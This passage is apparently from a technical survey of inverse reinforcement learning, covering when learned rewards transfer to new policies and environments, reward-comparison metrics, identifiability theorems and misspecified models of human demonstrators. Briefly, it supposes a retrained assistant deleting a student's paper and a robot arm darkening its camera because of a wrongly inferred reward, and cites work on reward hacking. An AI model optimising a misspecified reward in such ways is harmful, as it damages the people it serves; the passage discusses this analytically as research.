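Two other methods aim at reusable rewards without AIRL's split into g and h. Ni and colleagues' f-IRL (2020) learns a single stationary reward by using gradient descent to reduce a divergence between the expert's and the policy's state distributions. McKinney and colleagues report that new policies trained on f-IRL's rewards matched the expert. Behavioural cloning IRL (2023) adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it reproduces the demonstrations. According to Zhang and colleagues, maximum entropy methods instead try to maximise rewards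 around the demonstrations, which gives no direct guarantee about a policy that starts elsewhere.

### Why new policies fail

A learned reward is accurate only where it had training data. In adversarial training, the data come from the expert and from the successive policies trained against the reward. As the policy improves, both sources concentrate on the same good behaviour, and elsewhere the neural network has to extrapolate. A new policy starts with random behaviour, which is probably far from the region where the reward is reliable.

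McKinney and colleagues studied this with rewards learned from preferences. The learner sees pairs of short clips and is told which one is better. In these experiments, a program made the comparisons using the true reward. On the half-cheetah, they held the number of comparisons constant and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of collecting clips, so that its total training during reward learning ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. More training gave better samplers but worse relearners. They ran reward learning ten times for each setting and retrained five policies on each reward, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one bad run.

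The clips may explain this. With 8 million steps, nearly all of them showed good running, while with 1 million they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues think the reward learned with 8 million steps could distinguish good running from slightly better running but gave poor guidance to a cheetah that could not yet run. They did not find the same effect in their small tabular environment, so it may depend on the task.

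A different failure occurred in the tabular environment, which has two rooms joined by a doorway and rewards the agent for staying in the inner room. Samplers soon learned to stay there, so the data contained little about the outer room. A single reward network sometimes gave a state in the outer room a higher value than any state in the inner room. Some relearners then did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, and some of those earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, although the samplers hardly changed.

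Averaging helps because it reduces the largest error, which a good optimiser will find. Suppose a network's errors in 1,000 unvisited states are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest error will typically be about 0.32, and averaging five such networks reduces it to about 0.14. If the inner room is actually better by 0.2, a policy trained on a single network will often go to the wrong place, while one trained on the average usually won't.

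Longer training can expose the same kind of error. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting a faulty reward with feedback. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. They advise using the same number of steps for both. This is sensible, but it means the reward is safe only under limited optimisation.

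These studies did not use demonstrations, so they are only indirect evidence about IRL. But the same mechanism should apply to IRL, because a demonstration set is even more concentrated on good behaviour than McKinney and colleagues' clips. The mechanism also fits the results of guided cost learning's pouring task, where optimizing the frozen cost worked much worse than using the policy trained alongside it.

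### Comparing rewards directly

Retraining a policy on a learned reward is slow, and the result depends on the optimiser, so researchers have looked for ways to compare the learned reward with the true one directly. Subtracting one from the other isn't enough, because rewards that differ only by shaping or scale can produce the same optimal policy.

EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes both effects. It first replaces each reward r with

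C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)],

where the average is over states S and S′ and actions A drawn from a fixed distribution that the researcher chooses. If r contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), everything involving Φ cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, which ignores scale, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

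For state-only rewards, C simplifies to γ times the difference between r(s′) and the average reward, so EPIC measures how well the two rewards correlate across states. With equal weight on the three places, the charging robot's faulty reward, (−5, 2.9, 3), and the true one, (−1, −1, 0), have a correlation of 0.51 and an EPIC distance of 0.50. A single number can't distinguish the cases where the faulty reward produced perfect behaviour, in the original building and after the technician swapped the wires, from the one where it failed, when the door sill became slippery.

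A small EPIC distance can also be misleading. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 states have a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0. A learned reward is correct everywhere except in one state whose true reward is 0, which it values at 2. With equal weight on all states, the EPIC distance is only 0.10. But if the robot can reach that state and stay there, a policy trained well on the learned reward will stay there and receive no further true reward. Any guarantee based on the distance has to account for the ratio between how often a policy visits a state and the weight that state has in the distance. Here that ratio is close to 1,000.

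Later measures address some of these problems. Wulfe and colleagues (2022) use a model of the dynamics to focus the comparison on plausible transitions. The STARC metrics of Skalse and colleagues (2023) give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss in performance, but those bounds hold for one set of dynamics, and transfer involves at least two.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) tested reward networks trained by regression on the true reward, using transitions from an expert. When the researchers added a second goal to the environment, the learned reward's values became substantially wrong, but policies trained on the learned and true rewards had almost identical returns. The paper attributes the similar returns to luck and describes another environment in which the same reward would fail completely.

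### Results from 2026

Most of these tests used artificial experts, but *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) used 3,186 real voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. The researchers divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells about 7 kilometres wide, learned rewards from the voyages, froze those rewards, and trained new policies to sail between start and goal pairs held out from training. The table shows the average log-probability that each method gave to the ships' real moves, and how often a new policy reached its goal.

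| Reward | Log-probability of real moves | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | −1.90 | 9% |
| Maximum causal entropy, linear | −1.76 | 18% |
| AIRL, one score for states and actions | −1.49 | 59% |
| GAIL's discriminator | −1.38 | 62% |
| AIRL, state-only g with h | −1.43 | 81% |

Splitting the score into g and h helped on real data, as Fu and colleagues had intended. GAIL's result is more surprising, but its discriminator presumably still contained useful information because the policy did not match the expert perfectly. GAIL's success rate also varied more between runs than the success rate of either AIRL reward.

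New policies trained on the linear reward reached 38% of their goals at first, then got worse as they learned to loiter in high-reward areas. Yet planning directly with that reward gave the most realistic routes of the methods compared, while the single-score AIRL reward gave routes at least 12 times too long. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to judge a learned reward. They measured transfer only on the map and dynamics used in training. Nobody knows the crews' true reward, so a policy that reached port by a dangerous route would still count as a success.

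*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tested changes in dynamics much more thoroughly, but on small artificial problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, then faced 1,000 new sets of dynamics. Some learners saw the expert under one set of dynamics and others under up to ten. The table gives the worst loss of return over the 1,000 tests, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the "evenly varied" column, the ten training dynamics all differed from one another to a similar degree. In the other column, some were near-duplicates and some were very unusual.

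| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, learner chooses the dynamics | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, ten dynamics in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Behavioural cloning, one set of dynamics | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL, one set of dynamics | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL's discriminator, one set of dynamics | 26.6 | 96.1 |

With demonstrations from one set of dynamics, freezing the learned reward and retraining on it did worse than simply copying the expert's actions, though IRL is motivated by the expectation that it will do better. These rewards could depend on actions as well as states, so the experiment did not test state-only AIRL. Spreading the same number of demonstrations over ten evenly varied sets of dynamics cut the worst loss by more than 80%.

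Villin and colleagues then let the learner choose which of 100 random mazes each new demonstration would come from, and it picked the one where it expected to learn most. After 20 demonstrations, it did as well as a learner that had seen 100 demonstrations from mazes taken in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these, so the learner could infer that all the ordinary squares the expert could reach were worth the same.

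## When transfer can be guaranteed (2021 to 2026)

Theoretical work that began in 2021 explains why Villin and colleagues' rewards transferred much better when the demonstrations came from several sets of dynamics. The early work assumed an observer who knows the expert's policy perfectly, and later work considered observers who have a finite number of demonstrations.

### What one expert reveals

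The expert in this theory is entropy-regularised, which means that it maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. The number λ is the temperature. When λ is close to zero, the expert almost always takes the best action, and when λ is large, it acts almost at random. The equations of maximum causal entropy, also called soft Bellman equations, then become

- V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), summed over actions
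- π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

Q(s, a) is still the reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Taking the logarithm of the policy equation and writing Q out in full gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

An observer who knows the policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues proved that V could be any function of the state. If we replace V with any function v and call the resulting reward r, then r plus the discounted average of v equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s). Substituting this into the equation for V gives v(s), because the probabilities π(a | s) add up to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equations for this reward. Since they have only one solution, π is the optimal policy.

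Any two rewards that fit the same expert therefore differ by v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′), which is potential shaping averaged over next states. Skalse and colleagues also prove this.

An ordinary optimal expert leaves much more ambiguity. Here, the action frequencies also determine the penalties in the feasible set, so only the state values remain unknown.

Even so, the remaining ambiguity can ruin transfer. Suppose a robot moves between a left room and a right room. From either room, the command "left" takes it to the left room and "right" to the right room. The true reward is 1 per step in the left room and 0 in the right room, the temperature is 1 and γ is 0.9. Being in the left room is worth exactly 1 more than being in the right room, because the same moves are available from both. The expert therefore chooses "left" with probability e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 1), or 71%, in both rooms.

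Another expert, who doesn't care about rooms but earns 0.9 for every "left" command, also chooses "left" 71% of the time. The room reward and the command reward differ by exactly the shaping term with v equal to 1 in the left room and 0 in the right, so no amount of data from this building could distinguish them.

### A second environment

If a technician swaps the robot's wires, an expert with the room reward chooses "right" 71% of the time, while an expert with the command reward still chooses "left".

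Cao and colleagues prove that this works whenever the two environments differ in the right way. Both experts have the same reward, so the formula above must give the same answer in both environments:

λ log π₁ + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁ v₁(s′) = λ log π₂ + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂ v₂(s′)

There is one such equation for every state and action, and the unknowns are the values v₁ and v₂. Adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy, so the equations can never determine that constant. If they leave nothing else undetermined, the reward is known up to that constant.

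Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. They write the coefficients of v₁ and v₂ as a matrix with one row per state-action pair. With |S| states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is the number of columns left after discarding every column that the others already determine. For the two-room robot before and after the rewiring, the matrix is

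| Room, command | v₁(left) | v₁(right) | v₂(left) | v₂(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, "left" | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Left, "right" | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Right, "left" | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Right, "right" | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |

In every row, the two v₁ entries sum to 0.1, and so do the two v₂ entries. Any three columns therefore determine the fourth. There is no other redundancy, so the rank is 3, as required. The signs of the v₂ columns don't affect the rank. If the second building were identical to the first, the v₂ columns would repeat the v₁ columns and the rank would be 2.

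Observing an expert with a different discount factor can serve in place of observing one in a different building. With γ = 0.5, an expert with the room reward chooses "left" only 62% of the time, while an expert with the command reward still chooses it 71% of the time. It can also help if the task always ends after a fixed number of steps. An expert with the room reward then chooses its last command at random, because that command cannot affect any later reward, while an expert with the command reward does not. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues to show that one expert is enough in many tasks of this kind. The observer has to know when the task ends and what the final state is worth, and needs enough runs to see how behaviour changes as the deadline approaches.

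Restricting the reward to states, as AIRL does, excludes the command reward. Cao and colleagues prove that one expert is then enough to identify the reward, provided that only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action. Kang sets the same condition for AIRL. Rolland and colleagues point out that, for rewards that depend on actions, two discount factors are enough exactly when this condition holds.

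They tested the rank condition on a grid of 100 cells. Both experts had the same reward and discount factor, but one slipped to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.4. This difference was enough to recover the reward up to a constant from the experts' exact policies.

### When identification is impossible or unnecessary

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts can identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of the robot and the rest of the state. For example, a delivery robot cannot affect the weather, so adding a bonus for sunshine to its reward raises the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change the robot's behaviour.

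For the same reason, the bonus does no harm when an engineer retrains the robot, as long as the robot still cannot influence the weather. A reward can therefore transfer to a particular environment without being identified. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits experts in two environments will also produce optimal behaviour in a third if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

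In a grid with wind, experts from four environments with different wind patterns were enough for transfer to any new wind pattern, although the reward remained unidentified. In a model of a company's investment decisions, the rank was 552, below the required 799. The researchers could recover the reward exactly once they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known accounting features. Hand-made features limit what rewards can express, as they did in 2004, but make them much easier to identify.

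### A reward with the wrong sign

These results assume exact knowledge of each expert's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank condition guarantees little without that knowledge.

Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two commands. The true reward is 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The temperature is 1 and γ is 0.9. In one training environment, the robot's next state is 0 with probability 75%, whatever it does. In the other, the probability is 25%, except that command 0 in state 0 raises it to 25% + β. The rank is 3 and the condition holds for any β above zero, however small.

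Suppose β is 0.01. The expert in the 75% environment chooses at random, since its commands have no effect. The other expert's commands have very little effect, and in state 0 it chooses command 0 about 49.8% of the time. If the true reward were negated, this expert would choose command 0 about 50.2% of the time. An observer would need roughly 200,000 recorded choices for the observed frequency to be two standard errors from 50%. With fewer, the negated reward fits the data about as well as the true one.

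In a new environment, command 0 keeps the robot in state 0, while any other choice leads to state 1, where the robot then stays forever. A robot trained on the negated reward clings to state 0, choosing command 0 there 96% of the time. Averaged over the two starting states and counting the entropy bonus, the best policy earns about 16.2 and this robot earns 4.81 less. (The paper's printed definition of the new environment has the two states the other way round, which would make the loss about 1.1.)

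Cao and colleagues had warned in 2021 that their equations might be poorly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies could become large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues gave a safety margin for errors in the estimated dynamics, but not for errors in the policies. There was still no measure of how different two environments are for the purpose of learning a reward.

### The angle between two environments

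Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if a policy trained on it loses at most ε under the true reward, for every dynamics in the set. To find out when this holds, they treat each reward as a point in a space with one axis per state-action pair. The rewards that fit an expert are the true reward plus any shaping term, and they form a flat surface in this space. Experts in two environments give two such surfaces, and the true reward lies where they cross.

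A small error in each surface leaves the recovered reward close to the true one if the surfaces cross at a wide angle, but can move it far away if they are nearly parallel. Principal angles measure how close to parallel surfaces of any dimension are. The smallest is always zero, because both surfaces include the direction that adds a constant to every reward, so the second angle is the one that matters for learning from two experts.

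For the two-room robot, ignoring constants, the shaping terms in each building lie along a single direction. With v equal to 1 in the left room and −1 in the right, they are (0.1, 1.9, −1.9, −0.1) before the rewiring and (1.9, 0.1, −0.1, −1.9) after it. The cosine of the angle between these directions is 0.76 / 7.24, or 0.105, so the angle is 84 degrees. For the misleading pair of environments with β = 0.01, the angle is about 0.4 degrees. The robot lands in state 0 about 75% of the time in one of those environments and 25% in the other, but this difference affects every command equally, so by itself it adds no information about the reward.

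The guarantee for two experts is as follows. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, that reward is ε-transferable to all possible dynamics, with

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where θ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants of the task. At 84 degrees, dividing by sin²(θ/2) multiplies the error by 2.2. At 0.4 degrees, it multiplies the error by about 98,000.

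The constants are a serious weakness. In the two-room example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the published formula multiplies ε̂ by more than 10¹⁶, so no realistic number of demonstrations would bring the bound below the largest possible loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, and point out that the theorem gives a sufficient condition for the worst case. The theorem is more useful for choosing environments than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

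Their experiment supports this reading. Two experts each crossed a grid in wind, with the second expert's wind at right angles to the first's. The researchers varied the wind's strength and collected between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. Stronger wind widened the angle between the environments. With a wider angle, the learned reward was closer to the true one and transferred better, both to a new wind direction and to a windless grid where each command had a different effect.

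For a single expert, the loss in a new environment is at most

(2/η) × max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max),

where D is the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but leave the second term unchanged. An engineer should therefore vary the dynamics widely when collecting demonstrations, and should expect a reward learned under one set of dynamics to work only under similar ones, unless something else restricts the reward.

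### Does AIRL's environment matter?

AIRL learns from one expert and relies on a state-only reward to remove the ambiguity. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this nearly always works in large environments. Their condition, for a discount factor close to 1, is that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of state-transition probabilities under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix, and |S| is the number of states.

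An engineer seldom knows P, so the analysis treats it as random, with each row drawn uniformly from all possible probability distributions. It then uses random matrix theory to find the singular values of P − I, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. Each zero singular value lowers the rank by one. As the number of states grows, exactly one singular value is zero and the others approach 1, so the condition holds with a wide margin. The result still holds when a few obstacles make some transitions impossible, and simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with it.

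Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL's practical failures come from training variance. Off-policy algorithms reuse data from earlier policies, and can correct for the difference between policies by multiplying each update by the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. The ratio averages 1, but its variation makes the updates noisier. This is another reason to learn the reward with an on-policy algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation.

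The rank condition is too weak to support this conclusion. P averages over the expert's actions, so it doesn't show whether different actions have different effects. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 75% environment, P − I has rows (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, −0.75), so its rank is 1 and the condition is satisfied. Yet the expert there acts at random under both the true reward and its negative, which are both state-only. The condition holds whenever the expert's policy can eventually reach every state from every other, which explains why random matrices satisfy it. Cao and colleagues' condition compares the effects of different actions, and it correctly fails in the 75% environment.

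The variance argument is also incomplete, because soft actor-critic, the off-policy algorithm in the experiments, does not normally use that ratio. The maze and ant results are still good evidence that the choice of optimiser matters, but they don't show that the environment is harmless.

### Choosing where to ask

A learner could choose where the expert demonstrates if some environments reveal more about the reward than others. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that suitably chosen environments can identify a state-only reward up to scale and a constant. Villin and colleagues prove how fast the transfer error shrinks when the learner chooses from a finite list of environments.

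They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal at a known temperature. The learner must also be able to compute or simulate how an expert with any given weights would behave in each environment. It uses this to work out how much the expert's behaviour would change if the weights changed slightly. If a change in the weights leaves behaviour in an environment the same, as potential shaping does, the learner cannot detect that change from demonstrations there.

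During a warm-up, the learner requests demonstrations from each environment in turn until its estimate of the weights is reliable. It then always picks the environment that would provide the most information about combinations of weights that are still uncertain.

After n demonstrations, the worst loss over the listed environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, because near the true weights the loss grows with the square of the error in the weights, and that error shrinks as 1/√n. Ten times as many demonstrations therefore cut the loss about tenfold, compared with about threefold under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bounds. A longer list of environments lengthens the warm-up but doesn't slow the decrease in loss afterwards. If the learner takes the environments in turn and only one is informative, the upper bound on the loss grows in proportion to the length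 of the list.

For an environment not on the list, the bound has an extra term for any aspect of the reward that matters there but that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations cannot reduce this term.

The guarantee does not cover the most impressive experimental result. In the maze experiment, the learner that needed 20 demonstrations instead of 100 skipped the warm-up that the proof requires. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The theoretical length of the warm-up depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues gave it a third of the budget. They suspect that, even without a warm-up, active selection starts by covering what the learner has not yet seen.

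They also used principal angles to build sets of ten environments with known differences. When all ten revealed the same information, choosing among them did not help, and copying the expert worked about as well as learning a reward. When the differences were uneven, the learner concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to most of the others and on the most unusual one.

Much of the gain in the evenly varied sets came from varying the dynamics. RIME, an imitation method that learns one policy from demonstrations under several dynamics without learning a reward, had a worst loss of 4.9 on the scale of the earlier table, much closer to the loss of active reward learning than to that of IRL with one set of dynamics. In the uneven sets, RIME's loss was 24.5, almost twice that of active reward learning, so learning a reward helped considerably more there.

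### From small grids to robot arms with cameras

Villin and colleagues' environments had at most 49 states, and Rolland and colleagues' had 400. A seven-jointed arm has 10¹⁴ states even on the coarse grid described earlier, and a 64 by 64 pixel greyscale image has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible values. Nobody could write down the rank matrix for a robot with that many states, let alone estimate its dynamics accurately enough to trust the result.

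Continuous formulations do not require listing the states. Cao and colleagues expect their results to carry over to this setting largely intact, and they work through a one-dimensional problem with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, where experts with two different discount factors are always enough. Contact between a gripper and an object is far from this linear case. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also expect their proofs to generalise, but with more difficulty, because the space of rewards becomes infinite-dimensional.

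Known features offer a more practical route, since Villin and colleagues' rate depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. They suggest using the last hidden layer of a neural network as the features. Their guarantee would then hold only if the true reward were a weighted sum of the features that layer had learned, which is hard to check from demonstrations. Their method also has to find an optimal policy for every environment it uses, and finding even one for a robot arm can take a lot of computation.

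The theorems also assume that all the environments share the same states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour introduce the transfer problem with the example of learning a reward from one car in one city and reusing it for a different car in another city. Their theory covers a change of road surface, but it covers a car with different controls only if someone first translates the new car's actions into the old car's. Moving a robot's camera causes a similar problem, because the same arrangement of objects produces different images.

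Cameras also record things the robot does not control, such as daylight and people in the background. Rolland and colleagues' negative result implies that demonstrations cannot determine how much reward to assign to them. This is harmless while they remain outside the robot's control, but if the learned reward happens to favor dark images, a retrained arm might learn to move in front of the lens.

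## What happens when the demonstrator is modelled wrongly (2018 to 2026)

Even a perfect expert's demonstrations leave some ambiguity about the reward, and the guarantees that limit this ambiguity also assume that the learner has the right model of how the expert chooses actions. The usual models assume that the expert either acts optimally or makes random errors that become exponentially less likely the more reward they lose. People fit neither model well. They repeat the same mistakes, plan only a few steps ahead and misjudge risks, and a person steering a robot with a joystick may lack the skill to make it do what they want.

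Collecting more demonstrations tends to average out random errors but not habitual ones. Suppose an operator drives a delivery robot by remote control and can take it through a narrow passage in 10 seconds or through a hall in 14. She cares only about time, but she misjudges the robot's width and thinks it will get stuck in the passage, so she takes the hall on 90% of trips. An engineer fits a maximum entropy model with two features, time and narrow passages, and already knows from other trips that each second lowers the reward by 0.5. The log-odds of taking the hall are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. The hall's extra 4 seconds alone would make them −2, so the fitted penalty for the passage is 4.2, equivalent to 8.4 seconds of driving. In a new building, a robot retrained on this reward will take detours of up to 8.4 seconds to avoid a narrow passage. More demonstrations of the same habit would make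 the engineer more confident in the wrong penalty.

Assuming the wrong bias can also do harm. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. If an engineer blames a weakness for short-term rewards, the student will seem to enjoy writing late at night, and an assistant trained on the inferred reward might delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

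### Why simple explanations do not help

The engineer could try to learn the operator's reward and her errors together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that her behaviour cannot separate the two, even if the engineer knows what she would do in every state. They call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a planner, and it includes all of a person's biases. Their argument has five steps:

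1. Any reward fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour.
2. The natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them.
3. Some absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. A short program can compute the behaviour from any planner and reward that fit it, so no explanation is much simpler than the behaviour itself. Another short program can turn the behaviour into an absurd explanation, for example that the operator wants nothing and acts by rote, or that each action she takes is its own reward.
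4. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour and adds little complexity. The operator could be trying to waste time and failing in exactly the right way.
5. A reasonable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

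A preference for simplicity would therefore favour an absurd explanation over the reasonable one. Demonstrations in more environments can remove the ambiguity from reward shaping, but they need not help here, because an arbitrary planner can behave in any way in each environment.

The first step is trivial to prove. The third and fourth hold up to a constant that depends on the programming language. This constant may matter because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the reversed explanation needs ten more bits, it is about a thousand times less likely. But the proof doesn't show that the reversed explanation is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann state the fifth step as a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive a person's goals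 from behaviour.

### Adding assumptions or evidence

People routinely infer each other's goals, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. One is that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which rules out the operator who wants to waste time. Another option is to learn the demonstrator's biases from tasks where the engineer already knows the reward.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds, assuming that each demonstrator plans the same way in every grid. A neural network modelled the planner, taking a map and a reward and producing a policy. In the version with known rewards, they trained the network on 7,000 grids, then froze it and inferred the rewards of another 1,000. In the other version, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted it and the unknown rewards together.

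The table shows the true return of an optimal policy for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible true return. In the two "assume" columns, the network had learned to imitate a standard agent and then stayed fixed. The last column replaces the network with an exact planning algorithm suited to an optimal demonstrator.

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume noisy | Learn from known rewards | Learn, starting near optimal | Exact planner |
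|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 | 98 |
| Overconfident | 88 | 71 | 82 | 87 | 98 |
| Noisy | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7 | 84 | 79 | 86 | 9 |
| Average of 12 demonstrators | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 | 72 |

Learning the planner gave the best averages. The version with no known rewards averaged 3% without the initial training on an optimal agent, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest. Wrong assumptions about noise did far more damage than wrong assumptions about overconfidence. Shah and colleagues suspect that a biased demonstrator who still reaches the best square reveals that square's location, which is nearly all a new policy needs in these grids.

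They conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a network. This is true for the optimal demonstrator, on which the exact planner scored 98%. But over all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner did worse than either learning method because it modelled the noise incorrectly. The experiment used 8,000 demonstrated policies per demonstrator and no human data, so it is weak evidence of what a robot could learn from twenty demonstrations by a person.

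The engineer could also gather other evidence, such as the operator's statement that she would use the passage if the robot fitted. Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with people's stated preferences in 2018. Such statements also need interpreting, since people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. A poker player who calls a bet may want to win and be relying on the odds, or may want her opponent to win and be taking his confidence as a sign of a strong hand. Her reasoning would help distinguish these cases, since the action is the same in both.

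A bias can help the learner infer a person's goals if the learner knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever its goals are, so its behaviour reveals nothing about them. But an optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows where that reward is.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model of the demonstrator still leave the learned reward with the right optimal policies, given unlimited data. If the learner assumes an optimal demonstrator, any error in that assumption can make these policies wrong. The older noisy model, in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ*), still gives the right optimal policies as long as, in every state, the demonstrator sometimes takes every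 action and takes the best ones most often.

The operator fails this test because she usually takes the slower route. If she took the passage on 60% of trips, the fitted penalty would be 1.6, or 3.2 seconds of driving. The passage saves 4 seconds, so a retrained robot would correctly use it. But the guarantee covers only the environment where the demonstrations took place. In another building, where the passage saved only 3 seconds, the robot would go the long way round.

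A wrong noise level is harmless in this model and in the maximum causal entropy model, because it only changes the scale of the learned reward. But Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if the learner assumes a discount factor that is wrong by any amount, a reward that fits the demonstrator perfectly can be almost unrelated to the true one.

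Potential shaping explains why. The robot that moves between two rooms earns 1 per step in the left room. If the expert's discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.91, the learner can add 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, with a potential Φ of 1,000 in the right room and 0 in the left, and fit the data equally well. This is because the added terms cancel over a run when the discount factor is 0.91. When it is 0.9, every step that ends in the right room leaves 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 uncancelled. This is ten times the reward for being in the left room, so a robot trained on the learned reward with the correct discount factor goes right. Reducing the error in the discount factor does not remove the problem, because a larger potential can produce the same leftover reward.

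Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for wrong dynamics. If a command is assumed to lead to room A or room B with equal probability, a bonus of 1,000 for reaching A and a penalty of 1,000 for reaching B cancel on average. If the true probabilities are 51% and 49%, the command earns an average reward of 20.

These theorems show that a bad reward can fit the demonstrations, but they don't show that an algorithm will choose it. A penalty on large rewards would discourage a potential of 1,000, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, provided that the true reward remains among them. If an engineer retrains the robot with the same wrong discount factor and changes nothing else, it will still behave like the demonstrator. The risk is that the learned reward will differ from the true one and fail to transfer to new conditions. In practice, the damage may also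 be more gradual than the theorems suggest. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that the experiments in *Human irrationality* found large errors in the reward when the model of the demonstrator was wrong, but smaller ones as the model improved.

### Experts who plan over different horizons

Assuming the wrong discount factor can lead to the wrong reward even when the reward depends only on the state. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share a state-only reward but discount the future differently, as doctors may when deciding how quickly to take a patient off a ventilator. Two experts with different discount factors can be enough to identify a reward, but only if the observer knows those factors. Yao and colleagues show that with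 the wrong factors, there may be no reward that fits, or exactly one up to a constant, which is not necessarily the true one.

In one toy domain, the experts had to weigh the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. With two experts, every pair of discount factors that the researchers tried had a reward function that fitted the experts' policies perfectly. About 40% of these reward functions generalised badly, with errors above 0.5 on new tasks. With three experts, a search in steps of 0.01 found a fitting reward function only for the true discount factors. Each extra expert adds more equations than unknowns, so wrong discount factors are more likely to produce a contradiction. The search used the experts' exact policies. A learner working from estimated policies has to accept approximate fits, so it rules out fewer wrong discount factors.

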